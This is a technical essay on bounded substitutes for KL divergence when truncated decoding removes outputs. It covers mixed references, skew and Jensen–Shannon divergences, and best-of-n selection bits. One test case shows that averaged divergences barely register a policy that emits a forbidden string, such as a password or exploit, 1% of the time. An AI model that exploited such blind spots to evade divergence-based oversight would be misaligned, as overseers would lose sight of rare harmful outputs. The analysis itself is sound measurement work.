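# Bounded substitutes for KL divergence when decoding truncates a language model's support

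## Truncated decoding, infinite KL and selection bits

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose one. The model's base distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to whole outputs before any truncation or further optimization. Developers often move away from that distribution deliberately, by training the model further or by drawing many outputs and keeping the best. They usually measure how far they have moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. KL also measures the amount of selection in bits, and it limits how much optimization can raise a score.

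Most popular decoding methods produce samplers that cannot generate some outputs. KL divergence measured against such a sampler is infinite if the outputs being measured include even one that the sampler cannot generate. Several substitutes can be finite when KL is infinite, but each lacks something that KL provides. They are KL against a reference with some of the base model mixed back in, total variation distance, Hellinger distance, and Rényi divergences of order below one.

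### How decoding removes outputs

The base probability of an output $y = y_1 \dots y_T$ is a product over steps,

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and the tokens so far. Drawing each token from its own factor reproduces $p$ exactly. Neural language models normally end in a softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero, so the support of $p$ (the set of outputs with probability above zero) contains every string, however odd.

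*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k sampling with k = 10, restricting sampling to the 10 most likely tokens. Unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and the model was not trained on such mistakes. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get too much of the probability. They also objected to a fixed k, because the number of reasonable continuations ranges from one to hundreds depending on the context. Their alternative, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, so the set shrinks when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and grows when it is spread over many.

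Both methods then rescale what remains. If $S_t$ is the set of tokens that survive at step $t$, and the kept mass $Z_t$ is their total base probability, the truncated sampler is

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})/Z_t & \text{if } y_t \in S_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Later methods change only the rule for choosing $S_t$. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes min-p as keeping tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. ε-sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability. The method in *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the tokens whose information content is closest to the average for that step, so it can drop the most probable token as well as tokens in the tail.

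In practice, truncation can leave only one possible next word. For prompts examined in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), top-p allowed only "Trump" after "Donald" and only "is" after "My name". If a model occasionally writes "Donald Knuth", that sampler assigns the text zero probability.

Greedy decoding truncates the most, since it always takes the most probable token. It is the limiting case of temperature sampling, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the top token, but at any temperature above zero every token keeps some probability. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) treats temperature and the truncation methods as the same kind of map from one distribution to another.

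Grammar-constrained decoding removes tokens to guarantee that the output is valid JSON, for example, or a well-formed database query. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that reads the partial output and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder discards the rest, which may well include the model's most probable ones. In an example from *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), the model puts most of its probability on "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. Greedy decoding then picks "real", which leads to "real disaster" instead of the correct answer, "major success". Unlike nucleus sampling, a grammar doesn't guarantee a high kept mass at every step.

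### When the divergence is infinite

Call the distribution whose outputs are under measurement the policy, $\pi$, and the distribution it is compared with the reference, $q$. The policy always comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

In words: draw outputs from the policy and average the log of how many times likelier the policy makes them than the reference does. Natural logs give the answer in nats and base-2 logs give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping the arguments changes the value, sometimes from finite to infinite. (Work on text evaluation often calls the policy-first order "reverse" KL.)

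An output that the policy never produces adds nothing to the KL sum. An output that the policy can produce but the reference cannot adds a positive probability times the log of a ratio with a zero denominator, which makes the sum infinite. So KL can be finite only if the policy's support lies inside the reference's support, a condition called absolute continuity. The effect of truncated decoding on KL therefore depends on which distribution loses tokens.

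Suppose first that only the policy is truncated, and the reference is the untruncated base. Every output of the policy is then possible under the reference, and the log ratio at each step is $-\log Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the kept mass. The KL divergence is the expected sum of these terms. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied reinforcement learning with truncated samplers in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. They measured a mean kept mass of 0.99 for a model with two billion parameters under top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. If every step kept exactly 0.99, the sampler's KL divergence from the base would be 0.0145 bits per token, or 14.5 bits over 1,000 tokens.

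When only the reference is truncated, removing a single token at any prefix the policy can reach makes KL infinite, and a policy that ends in an untruncated softmax can reach every prefix. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) found this problem when comparing generators with human text in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. In that comparison, human writing replaces the policy and the truncated generator is the reference, so nucleus and top-k samplers will probably score infinitely badly even where their text is better, which the paper calls "perhaps too harsh a penalty".

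Truncating both the policy and the reference usually does not help, because the KL divergence is finite only if the reference keeps every token that the policy keeps, at every prefix the policy can reach. When each model computes its mask from its own probabilities, the masks will almost certainly disagree somewhere in a long output, and the divergence is infinite if the reference drops even one token that the policy keeps. The problem is constant in reinforcement learning, because a fast sampler generates the training outputs while a slightly different model learns from them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes storing the sampler's masks and applying them to the model in training, so that the supports match. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, switch off nucleus truncation because their bound on policy improvement needs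 absolute continuity. Tuccio and colleagues use the grammar mask only to generate candidates, and compute every probability in the rewards and the loss with the unmasked models. They do this to preserve information about which valid strings are very unlikely under the unmasked model, since rescaling at each step can give such strings a high masked probability, and not to avoid infinite values. Among the 55 trainers, engines and published recipes in Wang and colleagues' survey that disclose their training sampler, 7 train with an uncorrected difference in truncation or temperature.

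Changing only the temperature reshapes the distribution but leaves its support unchanged, so the KL between a model at temperature 0.7 and the same model at temperature 1 is finite in both directions for outputs of bounded length. Greedy decoding reduces the support to one output per prompt. If it is the reference, every other policy has infinite KL from it, even one that departs from the greedy output once in a billion draws. If it is the policy and the base model is the reference, the KL is minus the log of the base model's probability of the greedy output, which is about 32 bits for 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each.

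It would be wrong to call these infinities errors. They are the right answer to the question "could this sampler have produced that output?" Someone who suspects that a provider is not running the nucleus sampler it advertises needs only one output containing a token outside the nucleus, and no amount of further data could overturn the conclusion. (In practice the edge of the nucleus is blurry: Yang and colleagues point out that two software engines running identical weights can still disagree on probabilities, through numerical precision among other things, and a borderline token might fall on either side.)

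Infinite KL is useless, though, as a measure of how much a policy selects from the base. Against a truncated reference, a policy identical to the base, a policy that produces one forbidden token in a million outputs, and a policy that writes only forbidden strings all get the same value, so nobody can use it to rank them, set a budget, or plot reward.

### Selection bits

The count that infinity destroys is a simple one. Take an event $A$, for instance "the output passes these tests", to which the base gives probability $2^{-k}$, and keep only outputs for which $A$ holds. The new policy gives each surviving output $p(y)/p(A)$, so the ratio to the base is the same for all of them, and

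$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(A)} = k \text{ bits}.$$

Keeping one output in 1,024 gives a KL of 10 bits from the base, and keeping one in a million gives about 20. These are selection bits, the base-2 log of how rare the selected outputs are under the base. Conditioning the base on $A$ gives the smallest KL, $k$ bits, of any policy whose outputs all lie in $A$. The KL is larger if the policy favours some members of $A$ beyond their base proportions.

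Grammar masks do this. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy base that is uniform over the 32 binary strings of length five, with a grammar that accepts 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. Conditioning the base on the grammar gives each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17. Masking token by token gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first digit is a fair coin flip and the grammar forces the rest after a 0. The two samplers have the same support, but the conditioned one has a KL divergence of $\log_2(32/17)$, or 0.91 bits, from the base, and the masked one has a divergence of 2 bits. The extra 1.09 bits result from looking only one token ahead and do not make the output any more valid.

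Best-of-n is the other standard way to select: draw n outputs from the base and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL takes a few lines to work out. Replace each output by its rank $u$, the share of base outputs that score no higher. If there are no ties and no single output has noticeable probability, the rank of one draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$, and that density is also the ratio of policy to base. The average of $\log u$ under it is $-1/n$, which gives

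$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} \text{ nats}.$$

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,024 it is 8.56 bits. Both are less than $\log_2 n$ (4 and 10 bits), because the best of n draws does not always fall in the top 1/n of outputs. For n = 16, it does so about 64% of the time.

Papers on reward optimization have used this formula for years as if it always held. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, uses it to measure the "degree of optimization" of a best-of-n policy. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the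 true KL never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that if no output has base probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. At n = 1,024 that is roughly two million times $\delta$, which is negligible for a page of free text but too loose a bound to be useful for a yes-or-no answer or a stock refusal.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound differently, using maxima of exponential random variables, and stated that it is exact when no two outputs share a score and the scores under the base have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Ties make the bound inexact, even for very long outputs. For example, with a pass-or-fail score and a pass rate of 1 in 8, the KL of best-of-n levels off at 3 bits, because once nearly every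 batch contains a pass, further draws have almost no effect.

Using the untruncated base as the reference avoids infinite KL, but it counts truncation itself as selection. Suppose a nucleus sampler keeps 0.95 of the base probability at each of 1,000 steps. Its outputs all lie in a set with base probability $0.95^{1000}$, about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so its KL from the base is 74 bits before any optimization. Running best-of-16 on top of it raises the KL to 76.6 bits. A safety researcher probably cares about the best-of-16 step, which contributed 2.65 of those bits. The full 76.6 bits measures how far the text is from what the model itself would write. Measuring what was added to the sampler already in use requires that sampler as the reference, which can make the KL infinite.

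### What a substitute has to do, and three cases to try it on

A replacement for KL should be finite when supports differ. It should also measure bits or convert to them, so that selection keeping one in a million of the base model's outputs corresponds to about 20 bits. KL also adds up over tokens. The KL of a whole output is the sum over steps of the expected KL between the next-token distributions, with the expectation over prefixes drawn from the policy. KL can be estimated by sampling outputs from the policy, computing their probabilities under both models, and averaging the log ratios.

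The remaining requirement concerns optimization pressure, which is how far a selection process can push a score, or a rare output, beyond what the base model would give. Mroueh proved that if the reward has thin (sub-Gaussian) tails under the reference, its average can rise by at most a constant times the square root of KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds the same square-root growth, up to a ceiling that depends on the amount of preference data. But KL is an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and it warns against comparing methods by KL alone. A substitute should be judged against what KL achieves, which is somewhat less than people tend to assume.

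Three cases with known answers make the comparison concrete.

| Case | Policy | Reference | KL from the reference | KL from the untruncated base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No selection | The base | The base after nucleus truncation, kept mass 0.95 at each of 1,000 steps | Infinite | 0 |
| 2. Known selection | The base conditioned on an event of probability $2^{-20}$ | The base | 20 bits | 20 bits |
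| 2. Known selection | Best of 16 | The base | 2.65 bits | 2.65 bits |
| 2. Known selection | Best of 1,024 | The base | 8.56 bits | 8.56 bits |
| 3. Escape | 99% the reference, 1% one forbidden string | The base without that string, whose base probability is $10^{-12}$ | Infinite | 0.32 bits |

In case 1 nobody has selected anything, so a measure of selection from the base should give zero or close to it. But the two distributions barely overlap. The escaped mass, which is the probability that the policy gives to outputs the reference cannot produce, is $1 - 0.95^{1000}$, or effectively 1, and more than half of the base's outputs have left the nucleus by the fourteenth token. A constant kept mass of 0.95 is a pessimistic idealization for a sampler with that threshold, because the threshold is only the minimum. The kept mass is close to 1 where the next token is nearly certain, which is how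 Wang and colleagues could measure a mean of 0.99. Yet even if the kept mass were 0.99 at every step, only about one base output in 23,000 would still be inside the nucleus after 1,000 tokens.

Case 2 involves no truncation. We include it for calibration, because a substitute that gives a sensible number in case 1 only by giving small numbers everywhere would be useless. For the two best-of-n policies, we assume that scores have no ties and that each individual output is rare, which makes the formula practically exact.

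The policy in case 3 hardly differs from its reference, except that one output in a hundred is a string the reference cannot produce, such as a password or a working exploit. Its KL against the reference is therefore infinite. Against the untruncated base, that string contributes $0.01 \times \log_2(0.01/10^{-12})$, which is 0.332 bits, and all other outputs together contribute $0.99 \times \log_2 0.99$, which is $-0.014$. The sum is 0.32 bits, slightly more than best-of-2 (0.28 bits), even though the policy raises the string's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, a factor of $10^{10}$.

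Mixing a little of the base back into the reference makes the KL finite, but that finite KL would not by itself raise an alarm here. KL averages the log ratio over the policy's outputs, and 1% of a very large log ratio is a small number. A coverage profile would show the jump, because it records how much of the policy's probability sits on outputs that the policy makes at least N times likelier than the reference does. A batch of 100 outputs from this policy also misses the string 37% of the time, and the estimated KL against the truncated reference is then $-0.0145$ bits, although the true value is infinite.

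## Mixing the base distribution back into the reference

The most direct way to keep KL finite against a truncated sampler is to give the outputs it removed a little of their base probability back. If $q$ is the truncated reference and $p$ is the base distribution, the smoothed reference is

$$q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,p,$$

where the mixing weight ε is a number between 0 and 1. This is a sampler that truncates most of the time and, with probability ε, does not.

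At ε = 0 the reference is the truncated sampler, and KL is infinite for any policy that can produce outputs the sampler excludes. At ε = 1 the reference is the untruncated base model, which gives the ordinary KL. Setting ε = 1 is the simplest fix for anyone who has the base probabilities, and it leaves nothing to tune. An intermediate ε can still be useful because KL from the untruncated base counts truncation itself as selection, which amounts to 74 bits for the nucleus sampler in case 1.

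### How ε determines the value

The smoothed reference gives every output at least ε times its base probability. So for any output $y$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q_\varepsilon(y)} \le \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)},$$

and averaging both sides over the policy's outputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_\varepsilon) \le \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The same argument applied to the other part of the mixture shows that the value is also at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ plus the KL from $q$ itself. At ε = 0.01, the added term is 0.0145 bits in this bound and 6.64 bits in the earlier one. A smoothed reference is attractive because this term is so small that a policy which stays inside the truncated sampler's support gets almost exactly its true KL from that sampler. If ε mixes whole outputs, best-of-16 on top of the nucleus sampler of case 1 has a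 KL of 2.66 bits from the smoothed reference, compared with 2.65 bits from the nucleus sampler itself and 76.6 bits from the base.

Policies that do escape are less well served. Write $m$ for the escaped mass. On an output that the truncated sampler cannot produce, $q_\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon\,p$. Splitting the sum into outputs that $q$ can and cannot produce gives, for small ε,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_\varepsilon) \approx m\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + C, \qquad C = \sum_{q(y)=0}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} + \sum_{q(y)>0}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

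The error in this approximation vanishes as ε goes to zero, and $C$ does not depend on ε. Dividing ε by ten therefore adds 3.32 bits per unit of escaped mass, even though the policy has not changed. If any mass escapes, an analyst can make the value as large as they like by choosing a small enough ε.

In case 3, where 1% of the policy's outputs are one forbidden string, the divergence grows slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the smoothed reference gives the string probability $10^{-14}$, so the string contributes $0.01 \times \log_2(0.01/10^{-14})$, or 0.399 bits. The other outputs contribute −0.014, for a total of 0.38 bits. The total rises to only 0.45 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.52 at ε = 0.000001, so even a very small ε does little to make the forbidden string easier to detect.

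### Mixing at every token or once per output

The definition does not specify which distributions ε mixes. Token mixing blends the two next-token distributions at every step, as if the sampler flipped a coin before each token to decide whether to truncate. Output mixing blends the probabilities of whole outputs, as if the sampler flipped one coin at the start and applied the result to every token. The two versions differ by only a line or two of code, since both need only the log probabilities of the text under $p$ and $q$.

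The measured divergence can be large even when the policy has selected nothing. In case 1 the policy is the base itself, and at each step it has a 5% chance of drawing a token outside the nucleus. Under token mixing with ε = 0.01, each such token adds $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Each of the other 95% of tokens subtracts 0.073 bits, because the smoothed reference makes them slightly more likely than the base does. The net divergence is 0.263 bits per token, or about 263 bits over 1,000 tokens. With ε = 0.0001 the total rises to about 594 bits. With a kept mass of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 52 bits.

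In the same case, output mixing gives at most 6.64 bits by the bound above, since the policy's KL from the base is zero. Almost every output falls outside the truncated support, so 6.64 is also the actual value. (At ε = 0.0001 it is 13.3.) A value of 6.64 bits is much closer to the correct answer of zero, but it still makes an unselected policy look as if it came from keeping one output in 100, a figure that comes only from 1/ε.

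The gap arises because output mixing penalizes a text only once for leaving the nucleus. The probability that the coin came up "no truncation", given the text so far, starts at ε, and each token inside the nucleus multiplies its odds by the kept mass. The first token outside the nucleus raises the probability to 1, because only the untruncated model could have written that token. From then on the reference is the base distribution. Token mixing flips a new coin at every step, so the penalty for a text with 50 tokens outside the nucleus is 50 times 6.64 bits, minus the small reductions from tokens inside it.

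With output mixing, when the policy is untruncated and its outputs are long, nearly all of them escape the truncated support, and the value is just the KL from the base plus $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose the policy is the base conditioned on an event of probability $2^{-20}$, and the reference is the nucleus sampler of case 1. At ε = 0.01 the value is 26.6 bits, of which 20 come from the selection and 6.6 from ε. Setting ε = 1, which makes the reference the base itself, would give the 20 bits alone.

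Output mixing does not always give the smaller number either. Suppose the policy and the reference are both nucleus samplers that keep 0.95 of the same base probabilities, but their masks differ slightly, so that at each step the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a token that the reference excludes. Similar mismatches happen in reinforcement learning when a trainer and a sampling engine compute masks separately. Over 1,000 tokens, 63% of outputs contain at least one excluded token. Output mixing compares the whole of each such output with the untruncated base, which adds 74 bits from the policy's own truncation to the 6.6 bits for leaving the reference's nucleus. The average over all outputs is about 51 bits. With token mixing, the reference returns to its nucleus after each excluded token, and the average is 7.4 bits.

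So output mixing suits a policy that does not truncate, and token mixing suits one that truncates almost as the reference does. Case 3 falls between them. If the reference blocks the forbidden string at a single token, both methods give 0.38 bits. If the string is a password of ten tokens that all lie outside the nucleus, token mixing penalizes each token, and the part of the value that comes from ε rises from 0.07 to 0.66 bits.

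### Adding a constant

Many evaluations mix in something other than the base. The commonest choice is a constant. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, wanted to compare truncated samplers by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each actual next word. A single excluded word makes perplexity infinite. They added a small constant $c$ to the probability of every token in the vocabulary $V$ and rescaled:

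$$\frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + c}{1 + c\,|V|}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every token's probability and renormalizing is token mixing with the uniform distribution, with a mixing weight of $c|V|/(1+c|V|)$. Papers usually call the constant ε, which can be misleading because the mixing weight is nearly $|V|$ times larger. Meister and colleagues used $c = 10^{-6}$ in their study of sampling adapters. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that gives the uniform distribution a weight of nearly 5%. A removed token then has a probability of about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or 20 bits of surprise.

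Each kept token also loses about 0.07 bits, so the truncated sampler diverges from its own smoothed version by roughly 71 bits over 1,000 tokens. With $c = 10^{-8}$, the total falls to 0.7 bits, while the penalty for a removed token rises to 26.6 bits. When Meister and colleagues repeated their plots with the smaller constant, the curves kept their shape and the axis values shifted slightly. That supports reading such plots for trends, but the absolute values still depend on the constant.

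Adding a constant also gives all removed tokens the same probability. Suppose a nucleus sampler excludes two words with base probabilities 0.04 and $10^{-7}$, and the policy equals the base. Mixing in the base at ε = 0.01 gives both words a penalty of 6.64 bits. With the constant $10^{-6}$, the penalty is 15.4 bits for the common word and −3.3 bits for the rare one, because the smoothed reference makes the rare word likelier than the base does. Martins and colleagues saw this flattening as useful because comparing the smoothed and original models shows how much truncation has damaged the model's ability to rank words. They also noted the drawback that the score describes a modified distribution, not the sparse one that generates the text.

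Adding a constant is practical because it doesn't require the base probabilities of the removed tokens, which an outsider may not have. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) compared probabilities obtained from language models with the known probability tables of 80 Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables that influence one another. One of their baselines used token probabilities directly. The interface returned only 20 candidates, so any state missing from that list got a probability of zero, which happened in 12% of cases for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. To keep KL finite, they added $10^{-8}$ to every entry of both distributions and rescaled.

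Adding such a small constant barely changes a table row of two or three entries. But a missing state whose true probability is one half then adds nearly 13 bits to the row's KL divergence, almost entirely because of the constant. The smoothing may partly explain why the token-probability baseline scored worse than random numbers.

Changing both distributions creates a separate problem for safety work by hiding large ratios between small probabilities. If a token has probability $10^{-9}$ under the policy and $10^{-12}$ under the reference, it is 1,000 times more likely under the policy. Adding $10^{-8}$ to both probabilities reduces that ratio to about 1.1.

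### Mixing in the policy

Another possibility is to mix in a little of the policy itself, which gives the skew divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,\pi\big).$$

Lee introduced the skew divergence in *Measures of Distributional Similarity* for word counts, where many reasonable word pairs never occur in the training data and KL is undefined. Lee wanted an asymmetric measure because "fruit" may be a good substitute for "apple" when the reverse is not true. The test used verbs and their objects from a year of Associated Press newswire. For each noun, a program used the most similar nouns to decide which of two equally common verbs had originally appeared with it. With 1% of the first distribution mixed into the second, the skew divergence gave better neighbours than any of the seven other measures. It cut the error rate by an average of 4% relative to the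 Jensen–Shannon divergence, the best measure in Lee's earlier work. In *On the Effectiveness of the Skew Divergence for Statistical Language Analysis*, Lee (2001) later found that it also beat KL computed from more sophisticated probability estimates.

The skew divergence needs no base probabilities and can never exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because the mixture always contains at least ε times the policy. *DistiLLM-2* gives a formula that makes the ceiling easy to see. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) writes the skew divergence as an f-divergence, which is the average, under the reference, of a convex function $f$ of the ratio $t$ of policy to reference probability. With ε as the policy's share,

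$$f(t) = t\log\frac{t}{\varepsilon t + 1 - \varepsilon}.$$

In any f-divergence, outputs that the reference cannot produce contribute the escaped mass (their total probability under the base distribution) times the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For KL, this ratio is $\log t$, which grows without bound. For the skew divergence, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

With equal weights the ceiling is 1 bit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two such terms, one from each distribution to their even mixture:

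$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\pi+q).$$

Martins and colleagues explain the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a fair coin flip that decides whether an output is drawn from the policy or the reference. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the output gives about the flip. It can't exceed 1 bit because a coin flip contains only 1 bit of information.

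The table applies these measures to the three test cases, with ε = 0.01 and mixing over whole outputs. All values are in bits.

| Case | KL from the untruncated base | KL with the base mixed in | Skew divergence | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No selection | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| 2. Event of probability $2^{-20}$ | 20 | 20 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| 2. Best of 16 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 0.61 |
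| 2. Best of 1,024 | 8.56 | 8.56 | 6.17 | 0.98 |
| 3. Escape | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Mixing in the base does not change case 2, because the reference there is already the untruncated base. The skew divergence is accurate for light selection, but it cannot exceed 6.64 bits, so it cannot be used to distinguish 20 bits of selection from 30, or either of them from an unselected policy in case 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an even lower maximum. In case 3, neither measure reflects how rarely the base writes the forbidden string. The reference gives the string probability zero, so both values would be the same if its base probability were one in a thousand instead of one in a trillion.

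These faults matter much less when the skew divergence is a training loss, which is now its main use. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DistiLLM*, pointed out that the gradient of the usual loss, KL from teacher to student, contains the ratio of teacher to student probability. It explodes when the student gives almost no probability to something that the teacher favours. Mixing 10% of the teacher into the student's side keeps that factor below 9, and 10% was the share that worked best in their experiments. (Readers comparing papers should know that Ko and colleagues use α for the weight on the first distribution, whereas Lee used it for the weight on the second, so Lee's α of 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 in theirs.)

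The version that puts the student first, as the policy comes first here, has performed well. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) compared four fixed losses on five teacher–student pairs. Of the four, the student-first skew divergence had the best average score for overlap with reference answers, 19.8, while the paper's own adaptive loss scored 20.1. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses skewed losses in both directions because they are more stable when teacher and student are continuing different texts.

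A distillation loss should be smallest when the student matches the teacher. The skew divergence meets this requirement whatever the mixing weight, because it is zero exactly when the two distributions match. DistiLLM-2 changes the weight during training, on a schedule that *SelecTKD* (2025) describes as a curriculum. A student too small to match its teacher will converge to a slightly different distribution under each weight, and the choice of weight then depends on which compromise works best. Changing the weight partway through a series of measurements, however, would make the later ones incomparable with the earlier ones.

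### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Smoothing a truncated reference may look like an arbitrary trick, but there is an argument that it puts back something that truncation took out. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* models each next-token distribution of a neural language model as a mixture,

$$p = \lambda\,P^* + (1-\lambda)\,U,$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution of the language, $U$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is near 1 and varies with the context. The explanation for $U$ lies in training. The training loss is a KL divergence, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for a word that actually occurs approaches zero. Models also typically see each piece of text only once, so the next piece can always contain a surprise. A model that is not certain that a word is impossible does better to hedge and give it a little probability. On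 this view truncation is an attempt to undo the hedging and recover the words that $P^*$ allows.

The effect is easy to see in older language models, because their designers added the smoothing by hand. An n-gram model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous few words in its training data, so it assigns zero probability to any continuation that does not appear there. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* describes a simple fix, which is to mix 99% of the n-gram model with 1% of the uniform distribution. This helps with scoring text, since every string now has some probability, but it makes generated text worse. Once the sampler draws a word from the uniform part, the new context does not appear in the training data, and the rest of the text is gibberish.

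A divergence only scores text, so the usual objection to smoothing does not apply to a smoothed reference. The algebra is also tidy. If truncation recovered $P^*$ perfectly, then token mixing would give

$$q_\varepsilon = \big(1-\varepsilon(1-\lambda)\big)\,P^* + \varepsilon(1-\lambda)\,U,$$

which is the original model with its smoothing reduced by a factor of ε. With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the uniform part shrinks from 20% to 0.2%.

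Real truncation is not that accurate. Nucleus sampling at 0.95, which allowed only "is" after "My name", can drop a word that has a 4% probability and belongs to the true distribution. This is a reason to mix in the base rather than a constant. If the removed tokens all came from near-uniform smoothing, the base would have almost no information about them and a constant would work as well, but some of them are ordinary English, and only the base has information about which ones. It is also a reason not to read too much into an escape, because the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ penalty at that token is the same for "My name was" as for gibberish.

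### Changing the sampler instead of the measurement

The methods so far change only the measurement, and the system still truncates as before. Some work on privacy instead mixes distributions in the deployed system. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) presents PMixED, a method for letting a model fine-tuned on private text answer questions without revealing whose text it learned from. PMixED splits the private data into 80 parts and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each. For every token, it picks a few copies at random, mixes each one's distribution with that of a public model, averages the results, and samples from the average.

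In PMixED, Flemings and colleagues set a limit on the divergence and solve for the mixing weight, whereas an analyst using a smoothed reference chooses the weight and then calculates the divergence. They give each private copy the largest weight that keeps the mixture's Rényi divergence (a relative of KL) from the public model under the limit in both directions. Because this divergence rises with the weight, they can find the largest allowed weight by repeatedly halving the search range. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for the ordinary fine-tuned model (lower is better).

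Their guarantee covers only plain sampling. They left top-k, nucleus and greedy decoding for later work because truncation can leak additional information. For example, if removing one private copy changed which tokens survive truncation, a single token could prove that the copy had been there, and no finite bound on the divergence would hold.

Mixing at every token also uses some of the privacy budget at every token. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) explain in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that spreading a fixed total budget over more tokens leaves less for each, so PMixED's output drifts towards the public model. Flemings and colleagues saw only a small loss when they went from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, but Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested up to a million. In their comparison, PMixED never kept more than 56% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and at a million tokens it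 kept between 1% and 3%. They note that SubMix, an earlier system, differs because it sets its mixing weight by how far the private models agree and uses its budget accordingly.

A developer could do the same with truncation and deploy the smoothed sampler itself. KL from that sampler would then be the true KL from the system in use, but some of the tail would come back. With the figures of case 1 and ε = 0.01, token mixing would let through an excluded token about once every 2,000 tokens, and output mixing would generate one output in 100 without truncation. Few developers would accept that to get a cleaner measurement. An analyst who only changes the reference should say so, because the resulting number is a distance from a sampler that nobody runs.

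### Choosing and reporting ε

No value of ε is correct, but some are easier to defend. Since the penalty for an escape is $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, an analyst can choose the penalty first and derive ε from it. For example, ε = $2^{-10}$ gives a penalty of 10 bits, the same as for keeping only one output in 1,024. Under output mixing, an analyst who thinks there is a 1% chance that a provider has switched truncation off for a given output also has a reason to use 0.01. An analyst should not choose the smallest ε the software can represent in order to get closer to the true KL, because the true KL is infinite.

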